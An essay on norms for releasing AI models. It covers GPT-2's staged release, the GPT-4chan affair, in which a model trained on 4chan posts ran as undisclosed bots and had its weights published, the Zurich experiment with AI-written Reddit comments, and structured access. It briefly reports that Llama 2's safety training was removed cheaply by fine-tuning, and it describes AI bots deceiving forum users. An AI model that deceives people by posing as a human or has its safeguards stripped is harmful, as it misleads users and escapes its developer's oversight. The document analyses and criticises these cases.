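# Norms for releasing AI models responsibly, and releases made to provoke

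## What it means to release an AI model, and how release became a matter of norms

Releasing an AI model means making it, or access to it, available to people outside the team that built it. Deploying a model means putting it to use where it affects people, which can happen without a release. For example, a bank that builds a model and runs it on its own loan applications has deployed the model without releasing it. Releases range from a chat page on a website to a file that anyone can download.

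Until 2019, AI researchers mostly shared models much as they shared papers. That year OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, held back a language model called GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Since then, developers, researchers, governments and hosting platforms (sites such as Hugging Face, where people can download or try models) have argued over who should get access to a new model, when, and after what checks.

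### What a developer hands over

An AI project produces several things that its makers can share or keep. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane describes how scientists usually train a model by a familiar method with some change, test it against similar models, and write a paper about the result. Besides the paper, they have the code that ran the experiment, the training data, and the trained model. The model consists of weights, which are learned numbers that define how it behaves, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains.

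For release, the important difference between these items is how much work each saves an outsider. From a paper, a competent group can learn roughly how to build something similar. Code and data save it much more work, but it still has to pay for the training. With the weights, it has the finished model, which it can run without asking anyone and alter by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data).

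A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and offer only an interface, through which users send in text and get text back. The interface can be a chat page or an API, which lets other software call the model. This arrangement is called structured access when the developer uses its control of the interface to limit and monitor use and to withdraw access.

Releasing a model's weights differs from offering access through an interface mainly in what the developer can still do afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a host keeps, which include monitoring use, capping the number of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, cutting off a user and shutting the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these controls over that copy. The new holder can strip out the safety training, compress the model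 to run on cheaper machines, and pass the result on. Deleting the file from the developer's site doesn't remove the copies other people hold. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible and puts the burden on what the developer does before release.

That control limits what outsiders can see. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as one that turns input into output by a hidden procedure, possibly involving several models and filters. A researcher who gets an odd answer can't tell which part produced it. With an open-weight model, the researcher can compute the probability the model assigns to every possible next word.

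A model that anyone can download may still be hard to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's availability from access to it, meaning whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, required at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in all. Small models derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, however, ran on a personal computer.

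### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six steps of release, in place of the two categories, "open" and "closed", that people often use when they argue about models. The steps are based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
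| Gradual or staged | More access over time, with pauses for research on harms | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own page or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers |

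Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is a timetable, while the other steps are levels of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 started as a staged release and ended up downloadable. Gating doesn't fit neatly either, since a developer can restrict a hosted service, an API or a download to people who apply or identify themselves. The developer can enforce the restriction on a hosted service by revoking access, but approved users can send a downloaded file to someone else. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI first opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

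Solaiman's timeline shows language models becoming more closed after GPT-2, especially the larger ones from big companies, while models with fewer than six billion parameters (another word for weights) stayed mostly towards the open end. The timeline doesn't show why this happened, since powerful models may need more care but are also worth the most to their owners. The trend also had exceptions, and in August 2025 OpenAI itself published the weights of a series called gpt-oss.

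### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for a page in a matching style, though it made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, mass-produced abusive or fake content on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

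In the announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to initially limit how many organisations could release such a model, which would give the field time to discuss what such systems would do.

February's announcement promised only a further public discussion in six months. "Staged release" came in an update in May, which defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. Staging can also proceed by group of users or by feature, but for GPT-2 it went by size:

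- February: about 120 million parameters
- May: about 350 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) treats staged release and partnership as one programme.

The partners divided up the feared harms. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether extremists could adapt the model. The universities of Oregon and Texas, OpenAI reported in August, were working on bias and on how well statistical tests could detect the model's output after fine-tuning. OpenAI published the main results with the final model:

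- **Credibility.** Cornell's respondents gave text from the 355-million model 6.07 out of 10, from the 774-million model 6.72, and from the full model 6.91.
- **Extremism.** The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and got synthetic propaganda for all four.
- **Detection.** OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low for use on its own.
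- **Misuse.** OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI was right to be cautious about the detector. If it mistakenly flagged 5 per cent of human writing on a site where one post in a hundred was machine-written, it would flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it caught.

OpenAI decided to go ahead because the last step up in size raised the credibility scores so little. This is an argument from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models already make possible. When the existing models are the developer's own, and each step is small enough, every release can look harmless compared with the one before, and nobody has to justify the total increase in risk.

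The lack of observed misuse is also hard to interpret. The fears may have been exaggerated, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unseen, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. OpenAI had also not yet made the full model public during the period it observed, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened had it released the full model in February.

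### The dispute over the delay

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the claim of danger as clickbait. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton (2019) thought that OpenAI's staff could well have been worried, but also that the laboratory had a record of pushing immature work into the news. His main objection was that GPT-2 was ordinary science, and he questioned what withholding it achieved if dozens of other groups could produce something like it within a month or two.

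Others objected that the delay made it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's results. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), pointed out that OpenAI had hand-picked its showcase samples and had not compared GPT-2 with some rival models. Readers believed the results because of the reputation OpenAI had earned by publishing work that others could test. Zhang also argued that secrecy makes more sense for weapons than for faked photographs, because knowing about a weapon doesn't make the public safer from it, but people became harder to fool with faked photographs once they knew about Photoshop. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

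A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, criticized the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release but did not say that OpenAI should have released the model.

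Events partly supported the argument from replication. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University copied the model and published the weights before OpenAI did, observing in *OpenGPT-2* that a strategy of delay depends on the model being hard to copy. Connor Leahy also trained a model of the same size, but decided to keep it private after talking to people on both sides. His *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* explains that the model turned out weaker than the original, but that releasing it could still have had some effect and would have undercut his message.

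So a developer's restraint gains time only while everyone else who could release the same thing also holds back. OpenAI could control its own releases but not Brown's, and this is the practical reason release became a question of norms and not just of one laboratory's judgement.

### From one company's experiment to publication norms

A norm is an expectation that members of a community hold one another to, mostly by praising, criticizing and sometimes refusing to cooperate. A law is enforced by a state and binds people whether or not they agree with it. A company policy binds the company that wrote it, which can usually change it. GPT-2's staged release was a company policy that OpenAI hoped would become a norm.

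The forms overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes "frontier AI safety frameworks", which are company policies that set out what a developer will do if its models reach certain thresholds. The European Union's AI Act is a law, but the code of practice attached to it, which Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have signed, is not binding. Criticism can still hurt a company that signs the code and then ignores it.

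The most systematic early attempt to write norms down came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. Two years of meetings showed its staff how little agreement there was. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were none of their business. Others felt responsible but had no idea what to do, and those who wanted to act disagreed about how to weigh open science against possible harm. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) nevertheless made six recommendations to three audiences:

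- **Researchers** should report more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power used, and should make talk about consequences normal.
- **Research leaders** should review possible harms early in a project and commend people who point them out.
- **Conferences and journals** should check whether authors have engaged with the consequences of their work, and should set up a separate review for papers that look risky.

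If a conference rejected papers because of the risks their authors admitted to, authors would stop disclosing those risks. The Partnership therefore wanted ordinary reviewers to judge only how seriously the authors had thought about harm, and a separate, mixed panel of experts to decide what to do about the harm. That panel could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code shared only with vetted people. The Partnership also told researchers to concentrate on the capability their own paper added and to scale the effort to the size of the advance.

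Some of this had already begun in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of broader impact. It introduced a checklist in 2021. But a conference can set rules only for the papers submitted to it, and a developer can put a model online without submitting one. The Partnership acknowledged that its advice was mainly about research papers and that the field had no comparable standards for launching products. It also conceded that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is withholding details for safety or to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's critics had faced this problem in 2019, and better disclosure in papers does not solve it.

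### Releases that people call provocative

A release is provocative if its maker intends or plainly expects it to shock or cause controversy. Microsoft's 2016 release of the chatbot Tay was a failed launch rather than a provocation. Microsoft suspended Tay less than a day after launch because it had picked up abusive language from users. Tay offended many people, but Microsoft had not intended it to.

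The word covers three practices. The first is building a model to offend, or deploying it where it will cause offense, as with GPT-4chan, a 2022 model whose maker trained it on posts from the forum 4chan and let it post there. The second is promoting a model for its lack of refusals and filters. Some developers who do this want controversy, while others just want customers who are tired of refusals, and only those who want controversy clearly fit the definition. The third is drawing attention to a model by announcing that it is dangerous.

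Developers openly advertise unrestricted models, but they usually deny critics' allegations that they called a model dangerous to get attention. In the case of GPT-2, the critics had some evidence. OpenAI briefed selected journalists under embargo, so that their stories all appeared on the same day, and Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen results from the large model while no researcher he knew of had. The Next Web, which reported the complaint, considered the embargo normal practice but still blamed OpenAI for mixing news about one model with a general warning about all such models. OpenAI replied that it wasn't certain GPT-2 was safe, but had never meant to present it as known to be dangerous. The phrase "too dangerous" came from headlines and does not appear in OpenAI's February announcement.

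All this shows that OpenAI wanted coverage. But it had also said it wanted a public debate, which requires coverage, so the press campaign doesn't show whether the warning was sincere. The same question about motive arose in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview.

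## GPT-4chan: a model released to provoke

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, published a video about a language model he had trained on one of the internet's most hateful message boards. He had already let the model post there for days without telling anyone it was a machine, and he made it available for anyone to download.

Kilcher trained the model, ran it on the forum in secret, publicised the result and gave away the weights. People who called the whole affair irresponsible often objected to only one or two of these four acts, and a defence of one doesn't always apply to the others.

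### From an archive of posts to ten bots

Kilcher started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model made by EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers. He fine-tuned it on an archive that academics had compiled to study 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, known as /pol/. The archive covered three and a half years of discussion, from 2016 to 2019. It held about 3.3 million threads according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), and 134.5 million posts according to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*. Both GPT-J and the archive were free to download.

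Kilcher then connected the model to a program that posted on /pol/ automatically, and hid his location so that the bot seemed to be posting from the Seychelles. The first bot ran for 48 hours, joined by nine others for the last 24. Together they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of everything posted on the board. He then improved the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

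Users quickly noticed the poster from the Seychelles but disagreed about what it was. Some suspected a bot, others a government agent or a team of agents. The best clue was that it often posted replies with no text. Real users did this too, but they attached a picture, which the bots couldn't do. Mellor (2022) reported in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* that users went on accusing one another of being machines after Kilcher had switched the bots off.

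Along with the video, Kilcher published the following, according to Andrey Kurenkov's history of the affair in The Gradient (2022):

- a website where anyone could talk to the model
- the weights, on Hugging Face, with a box on the page for trying them out
- code for running the model on a server
- the model's results on a set of standard tests
- a model card, which is a document describing a model's intended uses, results and limits

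Kilcher did not release the code for the bots, which he called the hard part of the engineering. His model card, *GPT-4chan*, listed racism, sexism, homophobia and antisemitism among the likely outputs. It strongly advised against deploying the model in the real world unless its behaviour was well understood and the deployment was strictly limited in scope, impact and duration. Kilcher could argue that he kept to the limits, since he ran the bots for only a few days. It is harder to argue that he understood the model's behaviour beforehand, because he first planned the run as a kind of Turing test to see how the model would fare among people.

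### Hugging Face reverses its decision

Kilcher had told Hugging Face about the model a few weeks before the release. After critics complained, the company first decided to leave the weights up but turn off the box for trying the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained why in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that the user KCramer opened on the model's page. He argued that the model card and the video carried clear warnings, that researchers could learn from comparing the model with others, and that it might help them study places like 4chan, whose text already ends up in the training data of ordinary models. He thought the bots were a bad idea and said he would have tried to talk Kilcher out of them.

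Other users replied that he had switched off the text box, which gave one answer at a time, but left the weights available, which let people automate thousands of answers, as Kilcher had just done. On 7 June Hugging Face's engineers hurried to release a feature for gating models, which they had already been building, and applied it to GPT-4chan. The company blocked downloads soon afterwards. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere.

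In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion he opened as ykilcher, Kilcher asked what he could do to get the model back and offered to accept warnings, registration or other conditions. The staff replied that they had weighed open, reproducible research against the spread of content that directly hurts people, and had decided that preventing the harm mattered more. They later made the block indefinite because they could find no licence or gate that would ensure that people used the model only for research. They also admitted that they should have asked Kilcher to delay the release when he first contacted them.

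### The condemnation letter

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement called "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They conceded that the AI community had no norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly, but held that its members still had to condemn clearly irresponsible practices. They connected /pol/ with white-supremacist violence, including the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. They accused Kilcher of deceptively posting over 30,000 messages in the board's style without disclosing that a bot had written them.

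Liang and Reich objected to the bot's deployment, not to the training as such. They wrote that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect it, but that the decision to deploy this bot met no test of reasonableness. They did not judge separately whether Kilcher should have published the weights. Reports of the letter blurred the distinctions between training, deployment and release. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* said the signatories condemned the model's creation, and Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, described the letter as a censure of its release.

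By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio; Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta; and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the five researchers who had compiled the archive of /pol/ posts, also signed. Their signatures complicate Vee's question of how much responsibility falls on the people who supplied the materials Kilcher used. They had published the archive so that others could study 4chan, and Kilcher's project would have been harder without it.

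Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but also objected to the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reported him as saying that a letter against "a single independent researcher" smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He thought there must be more civil and useful things to do.

Tran had a point about proportion. Hugging Face had blocked the model two weeks earlier, and Kilcher had told The Verge, in *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), that if he criticized himself for anything, it would be for starting the project. He planned to spend his time on things with a better outcome for the community. The letter could therefore do little about this model and mainly served to tell other people what was unacceptable, while one man took the criticism. But it is hard to state a norm without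 saying who broke it, especially when that person announced the act to a large audience under his own name.

More fundamentally, Vee questioned whether the letter's signatories could set rules for everyone else. Most of them worked at universities and large companies, and they were writing to thousands or perhaps millions of hobbyists who had never joined any "AI community" and had no obligation to it. This question is part of the larger dispute over who should decide on releases.

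### Training the model, and the claim that it was truthful

Hardly any critics objected to training a model on 4chan. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide who became Kilcher's most prominent critic, said there was nothing wrong with making and testing such a model. Kurenkov listed four earlier projects in which researchers had used models to generate hate speech to build better detectors, but none of those projects had released a model trained to produce it.

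GPT-4chan had a plausible use of the same kind. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can compare a comment's probability under GPT-4chan with its probability under the original GPT-J. A comment that is much more probable under GPT-4chan resembles what people write on /pol/. Kilcher reported in the model card that his first experiments with this method looked promising.

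He put much more emphasis on another result, announcing in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He based this on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of them about things that people commonly get wrong. A model trained on human writing learns these common mistakes too. Larger models did worse on the test, and *TruthfulQA* (2021) considered two explanations. Larger models may be better at learning what people write, including the mistakes, or the questions may exploit weaknesses of larger models that are unrelated to imitation. The test's makers had also used GPT-3 to help choose the questions, which put GPT-3 at a further disadvantage.

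In the multiple-choice version, the model has to pick the true answer from a list. GPT-4chan got 22.5 per cent right. Random guessing would get 22.6 per cent, or about one more question out of 817. GPT-J and GPT-3 scored lower still, so Kilcher was correct that his model had beaten them.

But a model's score can rise towards chance because the model has got worse. Suppose a question has four possible answers, one true and one a popular myth. A model that has absorbed the myth picks it every time and scores zero. If further training scrambles what the model has learned, so that it picks at random, it will be right a quarter of the time without having learned anything new about the subject. Kurenkov, in The Gradient, thought this was the most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's result, and added that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would produce an even higher score. A model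 that has learned to avoid the myths should score well above chance, as one of Anthropic's did at about the same time, with 31 per cent.

The model card called the improvement significant, but it used the word for any difference larger than the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance. Scientists usually require a difference of about twice the standard error.

GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 when it had to write its own answers. But an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so refusals and true remarks about something else count too. A model can therefore score well by going off topic. The grader, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human judgements of other models' answers, may have added to the problem. It matched human judgements 90 to 96 per cent of the time on models whose answers were not in its training data, but those models did not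 write like /pol/.

Kilcher later said he had meant to show that the benchmark was flawed. Kurenkov could not find anywhere that Kilcher had presented the result this way, while Mellor, The Next Web and Vee all credited him with raising the benchmark's shortcomings. Vee considered this a legitimate contribution to AI research, and she was right that it is useful to know that a model can beat GPT-3 on a truthfulness test by learning to talk like 4chan. According to the model card, however, GPT-4chan significantly outperformed the others on a benchmark "that measures whether a language model is truthful", and the card did not mention the score for guessing.

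The benchmark's makers eventually replaced the multiple-choice test, but for a different reason. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explained that models could get inflated scores on the old version and recommended offering only two answers, partly so that a model couldn't succeed by spotting the odd one out.

So the training was defensible and taught people something, though less than Kilcher claimed. It didn't require anything else he did, and he could have run all of these tests without posting on 4chan.

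### Posting without telling anyone

Kilcher's main defence of the bots was that they hadn't hurt anybody, and he asked people who accused him of causing harm for a concrete example. He said that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and that his bots were among the mildest posters there. He had limited how long they ran. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling".

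Oakden-Rayner answered from the standpoint of medicine, where researchers must obtain consent because doctors have a long history of harming experimental subjects, usually people with little power. Kilcher had shown machine-written abuse to a forum used by many teenagers, without their consent or any independent oversight. Oakden-Rayner said no ethics board would have approved it.

Others responded to Kilcher's demand for an example of harm. Anna Rogers, another researcher, compared reading such posts to passive smoking, where the damage accumulates but nobody can trace it to one cigarette. Roman Ring of DeepMind said that the bots had plainly fed 4chan's echo chamber and might have pushed someone over the edge. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that the request missed the point, because people can judge an act by the harm it obviously risks, before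 anyone is hurt.

Nobody documented an injury, and on a board that gets around 150,000 posts a day it is quite possible that there was none. But Kilcher hadn't looked for one. He counted posts and recorded replies but didn't measure how the bots affected the people who read them. His claim that users had only wondered about a poster from the Seychelles also fits badly with his video, in which he knew he had changed the board, at least for a while, and was pleased that users were still discussing the bots and that "Seychelles" had become slang.

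The objection about consent holds even if the bots were harmless. People on /pol/ had agreed to read vile things from strangers, but not to take part in a test of whether they could recognise a machine. Ethics boards sometimes allow researchers to deceive people when the study is worth it and can't work otherwise, and they normally expect the researchers to explain the deception afterwards. Kilcher didn't ask anyone to make that judgement. No board had authority over him because he was a YouTuber, but that made no difference to the people he deceived.

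### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had done something similar on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers posted comments written by language models to measure whether the comments could change people's minds. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, wrote that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

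The team told the forum's moderators about the study only when it was over, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The researchers said they had used 13 accounts, according to Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, though other reports put the number in the dozens. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, including some that claimed to come from a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators also objected that the researchers had used members' posting histories to work out their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics and tailor arguments to them, 9to5Mac reported.

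The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said the subject was so important to society that the study was necessary "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They reportedly found that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human members. If that is right, it supports their claim that the subject is important.

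The Zurich team didn't necessarily have to do the study this way. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the members, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Offline tests can't show how people react in a live argument, which is presumably why the Zurich team experimented on the forum itself. But researchers can also recruit people who agree to join a persuasion study without knowing which comments come from a machine. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, called the experiment unethical without qualification but argued that the public needs experiments on such questions.

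Unlike Kilcher, the Zurich team had gone through an ethics review. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study exceptionally challenging and made non-binding recommendations, which the researchers did not follow. The university stood by its approval and gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

The consequences were heavier than any Kilcher faced. Reddit banned the accounts and sent the university formal legal demands, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the ethics committee announced stricter reviews, in which it would consult the communities that researchers wanted to study. Zurich's data protection commissioner was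 concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her.

Kilcher posted more than 16 times as many messages as the Zurich researchers, and nobody checked his first, whereas the researchers read every comment before it went up. Yet the Zurich deception probably went deeper. Members of r/changemyview had come to argue in good faith, and some may have softened their views out of sympathy for a rape survivor who did not exist. The Zurich team used no shocking language and released no model, so preventing this kind of deception requires rules about disclosing bots as well as restrictions on who can download hateful models.

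### The video

Kilcher called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet" and titled his video accordingly. After the criticism began, he tweeted, "AI Ethics people just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to an old internet prank. Kurenkov went through the messages about the project on Kilcher's public Discord server and found that those involved had partly expected ethics researchers to react badly, but he found no written discussion of possible harms.

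GPT-4chan was a provocative release, since its maker, Kilcher, at least plainly expected the outrage. But outrage may not have been all he wanted. He spent about three months on the project and at first meant to write a paper about it. Kurenkov, who had publicly asked him whether he was just trying to cause drama, concluded that curiosity also played a part. The video became the fifth most watched on Kilcher's channel within days, but it earned him no advertising money.

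The publicity had some value, because it was how most people learned that one person with free tools could write a tenth of a large forum's posts. The Verge compared the case with Microsoft's Tay and observed that in 2016 it had taken a big company to put an offensive chatbot online. If Kilcher had said nothing, the people on /pol/ might never have found out who was behind the posts.

But Kilcher's presentation made the warning harder to take seriously. According to Vee, the video showed only the model's tamest output and linked to a second video for the rest. The argument then became a fight between Kilcher's fans and "AI ethics people", and Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. Publicity isn't wrong in itself, and a sober video about the same bots would have raised the same alarm. But this video also advertised a download, so judging its effects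 depends partly on whether the weights should have been available.

### The weights

Kilcher argued that others should be able to reproduce his results and that publishing the weights added no danger. He challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words. This argument from marginal risk resembles the one OpenAI had used for the last stage of GPT-2's release. He also told Vice that the model was hard to steer towards a particular target and would be useless for an organised hate campaign.

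Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had already done the first several steps in building a hate-speech bot, which someone who could program but knew nothing about AI would have found difficult. Kilcher had explained how to make the model, made it, and supplied code to run it. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked people to imagine what a hundred coordinated users could do, given that one man had posted 30,000 times in a few days.

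Both sides were partly right. GPT-J and the archive were already public, so withholding the weights would not have stopped a competent group from building the same model by paying for the fine-tuning. But the finished model did save less skilled people real work. The number of such people who wanted it is unknown. Nobody had reported any misuse after a few days, but that is little evidence about the following years.

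The research benefits, however, did not require a public download. Kilcher asked researchers to contact him if they wanted the records of the bots' conversations, and as Kurenkov pointed out, he could have done the same with the weights. Hugging Face's gate wasn't ready in time, but requests could have been handled by email. Oakden-Rayner suggested copying the way medical researchers share patient data, where applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and for one dataset must first pass a course in research ethics. Such a system would have kept GPT-4chan from most people who wanted it for amusement or abuse, with little inconvenience to those who wanted to study it, though any researcher given access could have passed it on.

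Critics disagreed about which of Kilcher's acts was worst. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan* argued that he might have been able to defend posting a limited amount on 4chan as part of a rigorous experiment, but that he had no reason to publish the model and lose control of what followed. Liang and Reich directed their letter at the bots, and they had the stronger case. Kilcher certainly deceived the people on /pol/, and his tests of the model did not require it. The harm from releasing the weights was less certain, because it depended on what strangers might do with a model they could have built themselves.

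Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, but similar models have since appeared on the site. In 2025 a user called v2ray uploaded two, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, explaining that nobody had made a serious 4chan model for a long time and that it was fun to talk to one. In the description, v2ray asks people to use the models only for research and to moderate the output before posting it online. The smaller model has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

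## The case for staged and restricted access

When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, the people who had already downloaded it kept their copies. Supporters of staged and restricted access want developers to avoid this by first giving a small number of people access that can be withdrawn, then widening it as the developers learn more about the model's effects. A developer knows least about those effects when it first lets outsiders use the model, and it can never take back weights it has published. Starting with restricted access may make some people wait a few months unnecessarily, but it lets the developer act if the model proves more harmful than expected.

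Supporters of restricted access don't have to want it for every model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, for example, recommends open weights for models meant for teaching, since a weak model can do only limited harm. It recommends adding identity checks and records of use as models become more capable, and keeping the weights of the most capable ones private.

### What control of the interface allows

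*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the main argument for keeping a model behind an interface. A model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can use to write an essay or sort posts by topic. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

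A developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around use controls by altering the model or building their own version. A limit on the number of queries, for instance, makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

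Restrictions on how people use a model do little if people can modify it freely. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, so tests of a published model reveal little about the versions that other people will make from it. Researchers have also removed a closed model's safety training through its developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can notice what a customer is doing and cut off their access.

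OpenAI's early service for GPT-3, for example, restricted how people could use the model. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case, and could change the rules later.

Shevlane argues that developers can't get the same result by publishing only part of a model, because no amount of information enables only the good uses of a technology. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would be offensive, so they published it without the final code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the model's full abilities. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger models, but this had a similar weakness because the smaller models were worse at everything,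 not just at writing fake news. For this reason, Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access.

To make up for the loss of outside scrutiny, Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. The developer could also give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others copy the model. These arrangements would restore some of the lost scrutiny, but the developer would still choose who gets to examine its model.

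The most serious harm from restricting access may be the research it prevents. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, point out that safety researchers need extensive access to do useful work. They argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones won't be, now may be the critical time to do that work. Developers also need this research to know when they can safely widen access, so restricting access too much can delay the point at which they can widen it.

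### Who gets access, and on what conditions

Less than three weeks before Kilcher published GPT-4chan, two of the people who would condemn him, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, had helped to propose a more orderly way of releasing models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, were writing about access for researchers, not consumer products. They divided the decision into four questions:

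- What to release: the developer can give access to the model itself, by running tests for researchers, offering an API or sharing the weights. It can also share what people need to build a model, such as a paper, code, data or computing power.
- To whom: they describe three rings of recipients, starting with colleagues the developer knows and trusts. The next ring is people who answer a public call and win approval, and the outermost is the general public.
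- When: this depends on the model, including its results on safety tests, and on the world outside, including which other models exist.
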